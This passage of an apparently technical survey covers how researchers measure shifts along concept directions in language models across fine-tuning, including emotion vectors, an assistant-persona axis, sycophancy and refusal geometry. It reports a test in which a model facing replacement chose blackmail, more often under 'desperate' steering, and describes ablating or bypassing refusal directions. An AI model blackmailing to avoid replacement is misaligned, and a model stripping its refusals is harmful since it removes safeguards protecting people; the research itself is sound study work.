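Researchers can measure how far tuning moves activations along a concept direction by keeping that direction fixed and running the same text through both models. This can detect a vector that tuning adds equally to every activation, which comparing the concept's directions before and after tuning can't reveal. The method requires estimating only one vector, but the result is meaningful only if that vector tracks the same concept in both models.

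### The projection shift

Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the activations of the earlier and the later model on a text $x$, at the same layer and token. For a direction $\hat d$ of length one, the projection shift is

$$s(x) = \big(h_B(x) - h_A(x)\big)^\top \hat d$$

As in comparisons of directions, both models have to read identical text.

Suppose that 100 prompts inviting flattery have an average projection of 4 in the SFT model and 7 in the DPO model, a rise of 3. On 100 neutral prompts, such as questions about train timetables, the average goes from 1 to 3, a rise of 2. Most of the movement therefore has nothing to do with invitations to flatter. Subtracting the neutral shift gives the part that is specific to the concept:

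$$\bar s_{\text{relevant}} - \bar s_{\text{neutral}} = 3 - 2 = 1$$

The correction makes the result noisier. If the shifts vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4, each average has a standard error of 0.4, and the rise of 3 is 7.5 standard errors from zero. The remaining 1 has a larger standard error, about 0.57, because the errors of both averages contribute to it, so it is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. A study may therefore have enough prompts to detect a raw shift but too few to detect a specific one.

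Subtracting the shift on neutral prompts also removes only changes that are the same size on all text. Suppose the average projection is 10 on relevant prompts and 5 on neutral ones, and tuning makes every activation 20% longer. The averages rise by 2 and 1, so the corrected shift is 1 even though nothing specific to flattery has changed. Dividing each projection by the length of its activation before averaging prevents this.

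The shift on neutral text can also reflect a real change in the model. A model that starts praising people who ask about timetables has become more sycophantic, and the correction would hide this. Researchers should therefore report both averages, along with the shifts along a few unrelated directions. If activations shift as much along those directions, the movement on neutral text probably isn't related to flattery.

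### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed use of a fixed set of directions comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel those emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The prompt barred the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

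The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, mostly using a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. If $\mu_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \mu_k$$

They then ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main axes along which the resulting activations vary, and removed from every vector the axes that together account for half of that variance.

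The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentions taking Tylenol, raising the stated dose from safe to dangerous increases the projection onto "afraid" and decreases the projection onto "calm". The vectors also affect behaviour. In one test, the model works as an email assistant that is about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time without steering, averaged over several such scenarios. In one scenario, adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length produced blackmail 72% of the time, and subtracting it produced none.

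Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say explicitly that the term doesn't imply subjective experience. A larger projection onto the "gloomy" vector means that an activation more closely resembles those on stories about gloomy characters. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. The researchers also looked for a vector that tracks a speaker's lasting emotional state but didn't find one. The experiments therefore show how the model represents emotion concepts and what effects those representations have, but they aren't evidence about whether it feels anything.

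### What post-training changed

To study post-training, the researchers used the same vectors in the base and post-trained versions of Sonnet 4.5. They gave both models neutral questions and emotionally difficult prompts, such as one from a user who has cut off friends in favour of the assistant. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In an earlier test with eight prompts, projections at this token correlated at 0.87 with those on the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. The measurement therefore mostly reflects the tone of the reply the model is about to write.

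The table gives a selection of the cosines, averaged over all prompts.

| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Vulnerable | 0.009 | 0.038 | +0.029 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Upset | −0.016 | 0.005 | +0.021 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 | +0.006 |
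| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Desperate | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

These cosines are small but not negligible. A change of 0.04 corresponds to about 4% of the activation's length, close to the 5% that had a large effect on blackmail. The comparison is rough because the cosines come from a single token and a different vector.

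Sofroniew and colleagues summarise the change as a move towards lower valence (less pleasant emotions) and lower arousal (less intense ones), but the full list fits this only partly. Serene, thankful, fulfilled and peaceful are pleasant, yet each rose by about 0.02. Upset, distressed and anxious, which are fairly intense, also rose, while the low-intensity sleepy and bored fell. The researchers also describe the change as a rise in introspective and restrained emotions and a fall in outwardly expressive ones. This fits better because it covers the drop in both playfulness and spite.

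The vectors' main axis of variation matches human ratings of valence fairly consistently across models, but the second axis matches arousal ratings less reliably, which is another reason for caution about arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) built emotion vectors for two open models from two sets of stories. The correlation with human arousal ratings reached 0.45 when a Gemma model had written the stories but stayed below 0.21 when Apertus had written them.

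The shifts also can't show whether post-training made the model represent more or less emotion overall. They can show only relative changes, such as brooding rising relative to playfulness, because of how the researchers built the vectors. Each vector is one emotion's average minus the average over all emotions, so the 171 vectors add up to zero, and removing the neutral axes doesn't change this. An activation that moves towards some vectors must therefore move away from others. In the published list, 88 emotions rose and 82 fell, and the average change was only about +0.001. It isn't exactly zero because cosines ignore the vectors' lengths.

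Most of the change also appeared on neutral prompts, so subtracting the neutral shift would remove most of the effect. Across the 171 emotions, the shifts on neutral and difficult prompts correlated at 0.90, and those on difficult prompts were somewhat larger. This looks much like a single vector added to every activation at the colon. Anthropic's training may have given the assistant a more subdued manner everywhere, or changed how the model represents the colon, which is ordinary punctuation in a base model but always precedes the assistant's reply in a chat model. Measuring the shifts along directions unrelated to emotion, or at other tokens of the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

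Some changes on individual prompts matter for sycophancy. When a user called the assistant "basically perfect", post-training lowered the projections onto the jubilant and ecstatic vectors and raised those onto brooding and gloomy. The base model replied that it was flattered but had flaws, while the post-trained model said that the praise was inaccurate and made it uncomfortable. However, no single vector summarises the change in sycophancy. Steering Sonnet 4.5 with the happy, loving or calm vector increased sycophancy, but post-training lowered the average projection onto happy and slightly raised those onto loving and calm.

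The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the change came from preference tuning. The differences between the two models were largest in the later layers, where the activations are closest to the reply.

### The Assistant Axis

A direction can also represent a whole character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one that separates the default assistant from other characters a chat model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 275 roles such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model checked whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it or didn't play it at all. The researchers averaged the activations over the reply tokens and did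 the same for 1,200 replies by the default assistant. The axis is

$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mu_r$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average activation for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of roles that the model fully played in at least ten replies.

They also ran PCA on the role vectors. The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the consultant end of this component's range, but well inside the range on each of the next nine components. The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. PCA used the role vectors and not the default assistant, so this agreement wasn't guaranteed. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two vectors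 aren't necessarily interchangeable. The researchers recommend the contrast for new models because the first component there may not distinguish the assistant from other roles.

Subtracting role-play activations from those of default replies cancels whatever the two share, which may include part of what makes the assistant distinctive. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that some of the sparse autoencoder features associated with the assistant in Gemma 3 4B persist during role-play, but disappear in the middle and later layers for characters in stories the model writes. Only a handful of these features survived their filters, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that an axis built from role-play measures immersion in a character at least as much as the presence of the assistant.

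Steering along the axis affects how easily a chat model changes character. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to invent another identity, and pushing them towards it reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona. In ordinary conversations, with the weights fixed, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end during discussions of code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about the nature of AI. Movement along the axis can therefore come from the conversation as well as from training, which is another reason to compare models on identical text.

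To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection $\tau$. With $\hat a$ for the axis scaled to length one, the edit is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \min\big(h^\top \hat a - \tau,\ 0\big)\,\hat a$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 5, the edit adds 2 along the axis when the projection is 3 and does nothing when the projection is above 5. Applying the edit to several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the overall scores on four tests of ability. But the threshold is specific to one version of the model. If later training raised every projection by 3, text that used to have a projection of 3 would have a projection of 6, and the edit would no longer change it.

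The axis also has an effect in base models, before any assistant training. The researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Completions about personality more often mentioned being friendly or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, later. The direction therefore has a related but different meaning in the base model, so a larger projection in the chat model wouldn't simply be more of something the base model already represented.

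### Persona vectors during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues (2025) built persona vectors by contrasting replies given under opposing instructions, then measured how far activations moved along these vectors during fine-tuning. According to Lu and colleagues, this work showed that training can shift a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. If the shift in projection predicts a change in behaviour, developers could use it to check a fine-tuned model before collecting any replies from it.

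To test whether the sycophancy vector tracks sycophancy, researchers can fine-tune many copies of a model on different data, measure each copy's shift along the vector, and have a judge model rate how sycophantic its replies are. A high correlation between the shifts and the ratings would support the claim, but it wouldn't show that the vector tracks sycophancy in particular. If data that makes a model more sycophantic also makes it more impolite and more malicious, the shift along the vector for any one of these traits would predict the ratings for all three. The control is to check whether the sycophancy vector predicts sycophancy ratings better than the other two vectors do.

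This control matters because traits tend to move together. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured shifts along seven trait directions at each fine-tuning checkpoint in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. PCA on 48 of these lists of seven shifts found one dominant axis, whose share of the variation was well above what random movements of the same size would produce. Leaving out any one of the four fine-tuning datasets barely changed the axis. When it was computed for one model family at a time, its cosine with the pooled axis ranged from 0.81 in Qwen to 0.96 in Gemma. These cosines are weaker evidence than they would be for activations, because there are only seven coordinates and random vectors in seven dimensions often have cosines of about 0.4. Still, they suggest that much of the movement along a "sycophancy" vector may be general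 drift that has little to do with sycophancy.

General drift can be enough for monitoring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, reports that a monitor based on such drift distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three kinds of data that its developers hadn't used to build it. The size of the shift is a less reliable guide to how bad the damage is. When the developers updated all of a model's weights, the shift reached its full size within ten training steps, so its size couldn't distinguish an early checkpoint from a much more harmful later one.

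Most of this fine-tuning was supervised, and some of it used data chosen to make the model worse, such as risky financial advice. Preference tuning uses a different loss, so a threshold calibrated on supervised fine-tuning may be wrong for it. To check, researchers could measure the shift between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it, and repeat the measurement with shuffled preference labels.

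### Whether the vector keeps its meaning

All of these measurements assume that the vector tracks the same concept before and after training. If it doesn't, a rotation of the concept's direction can look like a change in strength. Suppose that flattering text moves activations by 10 along the concept's direction in both models, but that tuning has turned this direction by 45 degrees. Measured along the tuned model's vector, the base model's activations extend only $10 \cos 45° \approx 7.1$, so flattery seems to have grown. The neutral-text correction doesn't help, because neutral text contains no flattery and shows no shift. Measuring along the base model's vector as well reveals the problem:

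| What tuning did | Along the tuned model's vector | Along the base model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened flattery, without rotation | 7.1 → 10 | 7.1 → 10 |
| Rotated flattery by 45 degrees, at constant strength | 7.1 → 10 | 10 → 7.1 |

Sofroniew and colleagues used only vectors from the post-trained model. They state that they assumed these vectors keep their meaning in the base model and did not try to measure changes in direction. Several of their results make the assumption plausible. Across emotions, the base and post-trained projections correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Steering with the vectors also changed the base model's choices between pairs of activities. An emotion's correlation with the model's preferences predicted its effect under steering, with a correlation of 0.87 in the base model and 0.85 in the post-trained model. The later layers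 of the base model therefore respond to these vectors much as those of the post-trained model do.

A simple rotation like the one in the table also can't explain the largest shifts, because it shrinks a projection without reversing its sign. The projection for brooding went from negative to positive, and the one for happy went from positive to negative. This argument isn't conclusive, because real activations contain much besides emotion, and the projection onto a vector that has rotated away from its concept will partly reflect that other content.

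Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the construction in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis again correlated with human ratings of valence, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 in Claude. Arousal also appeared, at 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. He argues that this supplies the evidence about directions that Anthropic's assumption needs. The result shows that a base model can have a similar arrangement of emotions, but that arrangement depends only on the angles between the vectors and would stay the same if training rotated them all together. Finding it in a different model family therefore can't show that Claude's own vectors kept their directions. Part of the arrangement is also present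 before any layer has processed the tokens, since Gemma's fixed token vectors gave a valence correlation of 0.48.

Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on replies written by the chat version, recomputed the role vectors from the base model's activations, and found nearly identical principal components. Because both models read the same text, differences in what they write can't have affected the comparison. The result covers one pair of models and the principal components of several hundred vectors, so an individual role's vector could still have changed direction.

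Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors from base checkpoints still steer the post-trained model. This also supports the assumption that a concept's direction stays fixed, but it doesn't show that the direction is exactly the same.

Estimating the vectors separately in each model would show, for each concept, whether the shift is a change in strength or a rotation of the vector. Anthropic could run its existing stories through the base version of Sonnet 4.5, compute a second set of 171 vectors, and measure the cosine similarity between each vector and its counterpart, corrected for sampling error. With 1,200 stories for each emotion, that error should be fairly small. If the two vectors nearly coincide, the published shift can be read as a change in strength. Otherwise, Anthropic would need to measure the base and post-trained activations along both vectors, and a rise along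 only one of them is probably a rotation.

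## Concepts that one direction captures poorly

Using angles, projections and steering strengths means assuming that a concept has one direction. This assumption can fail in four ways that need different remedies. A label such as "sycophancy" may cover several concepts that the model represents separately, or a single concept may take up several dimensions. The most useful direction may also change from one context to the next. A direction may also track its concept well but steer badly, because adding the same vector to every activation is a crude way to intervene.

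### Labels that cover several concepts

Contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, the usual way to find a refusal direction, mixes recognizing harm with preparing to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* separated the two by using harmful requests that chat models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the request, activations on answered harmful requests were close to those on refused harmful ones. At the last token of the template, just before the reply, they were closer to those on answered harmless requests. The models therefore seem to represent harm mostly at the end of the request and the decision whether to refuse mostly at the end of the template. Removing the template tokens after the request lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%.

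In Llama 2 7B Chat, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these two positions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is weak evidence on its own, since the change of position could lower the cosine. A steering test is more convincing. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". The refusal direction may partly encode a preference for negative wording, but the two vectors clearly have different effects.

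The distinction matters for comparisons across training. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their activations at the last token of those requests resembled the average for harmful prompts about as strongly as before. Measuring at that token would have shown almost no change, even though the models' behaviour had changed considerably.

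Sycophancy may also need more than one direction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied agreement with a user's false claims (such as that 18 − 12 is 5), agreement with true claims, and praise for the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means on each of nine datasets and took the axis that best fits all nine vectors. In Qwen3 30B Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

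The low cosine at layer 25 doesn't require two separate agreement mechanisms. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts the activation by $a$, and that a true claim shifts it by a perpendicular vector $t$. Each behaviour's direction is its own mean minus the mean of all other examples. If all four combinations of claim and response are equally common, agreement with true claims gives a multiple of $a + t$ and agreement with false claims a multiple of $a - t$, so

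$$\cos = \frac{\|a\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

The cosine is 0.99 when $t$ is 7% as long as $a$, and 0.07 when it is 93% as long. A model with a single agreement direction would therefore show the same fall in cosine if it computed only gradually whether the claim was true.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' main steering test doesn't rule this out either. Without steering, the model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Steering towards agreement with false claims therefore couldn't raise agreement with true ones, and steering away from agreement with true claims couldn't lower agreement with false ones. Steering along a single agreement direction would have looked just as selective. They report that the separation also holds on two harder benchmarks, one of which uses unscripted conversations of several turns, and a single direction is harder to reconcile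 with that result. There is a stronger case for treating praise as a separate concept, because its direction was nearly perpendicular to the others throughout.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophancy differently. In their "factual" conversations, the assistant has corrected a false claim and may give in when the user pushes back. In their "opinion" conversations, the assistant has stayed neutral and may adopt the user's view. They collected 500 sycophantic and 500 candid conversations of each type from two chat models and used them to train logistic regression probes.

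| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on factual | AUROC on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The difference-of-means vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. When used to steer Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other type of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector could move the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector could move it by only 19. Whether sycophancy has one direction can therefore depend on the model. But Baez and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the two sets of conversations may have contributed to these results.

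The Llama probe trained on both types did as well as the specialised ones, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. One direction can capture both because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each. An accurate "sycophancy" probe therefore doesn't show that sycophancy is one concept. Baez and colleagues steered Llama with two separate vectors and reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a combined vector. Some of this improvement may come from having two steering strengths to adjust instead of one.

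A combined direction can also rotate even when neither of its parts does. Suppose the factual and opinion directions are perpendicular and equally long, and preference tuning shortens the factual one to a third of its length. The combined direction changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.33, 1)$, a turn of 27 degrees. A researcher who estimated the two directions separately would find that neither had rotated and that the factual one had weakened.

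Models can also refuse for different reasons. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse as unsafe, and an answerable version of each. They studied three chat models and a copy of each that was further tuned on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed best, their cosine was 0.79 in the original Llama and Qwen models and 0.71 in Gemma. The extra tuning lowered it to 0.75 in both Llama and Qwen and to 0.70 in Gemma. Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to tell whether such small drops are real.

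Son and colleagues call the shared part dominant because each unit-length direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two directions and only 0.32 to 0.39 perpendicular to that line. These components equal $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ and $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, so they add no information beyond the cosine $c$. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71 along the line midway between them.

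In their transfer test, probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. The angle between two directions is the same both ways, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Many of the knowledge prompts mention invented people or things, so the probes trained on them may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would be useless on safety prompts. A badly placed threshold could also contribute, and reporting AUROC would help check this.

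### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Truth is the best-studied case of one concept that takes up several dimensions. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements differ in a space of at least two dimensions. One is a general truth direction $t_G$. The other, $t_P$, reverses when the statement contains a negation. To a first approximation,

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

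where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The difference of means is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. This could also account for the roughly perpendicular directions that Marks and Tegmark found for plain and negated statements.

One direction can still be enough to tell true statements from false ones. The general direction $t_G$ worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and realistic lies. However, *Truth is Universal* did not test how interventions in the plane affect a model's output, and a wider variety of statements might reveal further dimensions.

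Refusal may need even more. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for cones in activation space in which every direction controls refusal. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ contains every vector of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The researchers optimised each cone's basis vectors, drew 256 vectors from the cone, ablated them one at a time, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

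Steering alone can't establish that refusal involves several dimensions. Suppose that refusal depends only on the activation's component along one unit vector $\beta$. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $\beta$, and adding any of them would make refusal more likely. Ablation is a stricter test because, if the activation is $\beta$ itself, ablating one of these vectors removes only $0.45^2 = 20\%$ of the refusal signal. Ablation that works throughout a cone is therefore reasonable evidence for several dimensions, unless a small drop in the signal is enough to stop a refusal. It also suggests that the dimensions aren't redundant copies of the same decision, because the remaining copies would still trigger the refusal after one was removed.

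Optimised vectors might also rely on parts of the activation unrelated to refusal. Suppose a harmful prompt gives the activation $(10, 1)$ and only the second coordinate drives refusal. Ablating the direction $(0.98, 0.20)$ leaves about $(0.2, -1.0)$. This reverses the refusal coordinate from $1$ to about $-1$, even though the ablated direction is 78 degrees from the refusal axis. Differences of means computed from separate groups of prompts would be less prone to this problem, because they are not selected for their effect.

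Days of the week need two dimensions because they repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular arrangements of days and months, and reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calculations such as which day is two days after Monday. On a circle of radius 1, a direction pointing at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same projection, 0.62. Another direction could give all seven days different projections, but it couldn't keep Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday.

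In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little evidence that the points between two days on the circle are meaningful. When they moved activations around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. In sentences that expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the circle.

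These results concern whether the circle is continuous. Even seven separate clusters arranged in a circle need a plane rather than a single direction. Gupta and colleagues also note that days may be a special case because there are only seven of them. It is less certain that models calculate with the circle, because Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues which found that Llama does such calculations by ordinary base-10 addition. The practical lesson for other concepts is only that a midpoint may not have an intermediate meaning. For example, an activation halfway between the averages for candid and flattering replies need not correspond to mild flattery.

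### Stable rank and the wording of refusals

Counting dimensions requires a measure that ignores tiny ones, since sampling noise alone spreads a set of vectors over nearly every available dimension. Stable rank does this. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are the vectors, and $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are its singular values, then

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

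The numerator of the stable rank is the total squared length of the vectors, and the denominator is the most of it that any single axis can capture. Take four vectors of length 2, with a total squared length of 16. If all four lie along the first coordinate, the stable rank is 16/16 = 1. If one of them lies along the second coordinate instead, the best axis captures 12, and the stable rank is 16/12 ≈ 1.33. With two along each coordinate, it is 16/8 = 2.

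Labunets applied this measure to refusals in OLMo 2 1B Instruct. Each row was the activation on one harmful prompt minus the average activation on harmless ones, so the average row was the usual refusal direction. With 60 prompts, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3.

Labunets traces this to how refusals begin. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", the loss pulls the final activation on every harmful prompt in much the same direction, towards that token's output vector. The stable rank of the matrix that records each refusal's first token is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

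To test this, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions stayed the same, but the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the earliest checkpoints that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first tokens, the stable rank was higher and ablating the refusal direction removed fewer refusals. Groups of prompts drawn from an existing dataset showed the same pattern with no further training.

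The experiment links training text to how well ablation works, but it leaves some doubt about the number of dimensions. If the rows have an average $m$ and scatter around it in many dimensions with total variance $V$, the stable rank is roughly

$$\operatorname{sr} \approx 1 + \frac{V}{\|m\|^2}$$

The scatter includes differences in topic and wording unrelated to refusal. A rise in stable rank from 1.5 to 2 could mean that refusal now spans more dimensions, or only that the average shift has become 29% shorter. A shorter shift might also make ablation less effective. Reporting the length of the refusal direction alongside the stable rank would help distinguish these explanations.

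Stable rank also doesn't explain why ablation worked better on the released DPO checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B than on the SFT one, because Labunets found that stable rank was largely the same at both stages. Either DPO concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions, but within dimensions that contribute little to stable rank, or it changed how the later layers respond.

### A fixed average with a changing shape

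Preference tuning can change how many dimensions a concept uses without changing its difference of means. Suppose that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular in an SFT model, and that preference tuning removes $t_P$. On a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements, the difference of means is $2t_G$ both before and after tuning, and the separation between true and false statements along it doesn't change either.

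The directions for affirmative and negated statements are perpendicular before tuning and identical afterwards. Removing $t_G$ from the SFT model would leave affirmative statements separated along $t_P$, while removing it from the tuned model would leave no separation. A researcher who tracked only the combined direction would see ablation become more effective without knowing why.

The same could happen with sycophancy if tuning makes a model treat flattery about writing, business plans and personal decisions more alike. The average direction could stay the same while the directions for each topic moved closer to it.

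### Directions that depend on the context

Even within one model, the best way to promote a concept may differ from sentence to sentence. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. For a small vector $v$ added to the activation $h$, the change in this probability is approximately

$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\operatorname{corr}_p(r_c,\, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

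Here $J_h v$ is the change $v$ causes in the model's score for each word, and $r_c$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for other words. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. Capacity is how much $v$ changes the output overall, responsiveness is how much the probability of the concept's words can change in that context, and alignment is whether $v$ raises the scores of the concept's words relative to other words.

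Researchers computed the best-aligned direction for each of 50 concepts separately in eight neutral contexts, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers, directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular across contexts. They became more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction moved to another context achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the direction computed there in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

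A fixed direction can still be useful despite these numbers. Each local direction is tailored to a single context, so it includes whatever helps there. Suppose that every local direction is a mixture of one shared vector and an unrelated vector of its own, and that any two local directions have a cosine of 0.2. The shared vector then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with each of them, so it helps in every context, though less than the local direction does. The difference of means averages over many examples, so it should recover something like the shared vector. Consistent with this, the difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones and 26% more than linear probes. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These steered much better than ordinary probes, but often only about as well as the difference of means.

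The result still matters for choosing texts, because a direction estimated from business plans may be poorly aligned on medical questions in both the SFT and the DPO model, and researchers would learn little about tuning by testing it there. Alignment also depends on token position. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token. Intervening at "green" affected the final prediction 3.2 times as much as intervening at the last token, although the last token had more than three times the capacity.

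Responsiveness matters more directly for comparisons across training. If the concept's words have a total probability $P$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is small when the words are very unlikely. A vector that raises the log-odds of flattering words by 0.1 raises their probability by 2.5 percentage points when $P$ is 50% but by only 0.1 points when $P$ is 1%. After preference tuning has made flattery rare, the same vector will change its probability less, even if the later layers process the vector as before. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

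### When adding a vector is the problem

Suppose that reviews lie on a line, with negative ones at −2 and positive ones at 2. Adding 1 to all of them moves them to −1 and 3, which strengthens the positive reviews and weakens the negative ones. Multiplying the original positions by 1.5 moves them to −3 and 3, which strengthens both, although the direction is the same.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compared addition with conceptors, which are filters that keep some axes of variation and shrink others. If $R$ is the covariance of the activations on both sides of a contrast and $c$ is their average, the filter is

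$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; c + C\,(h - c)$$

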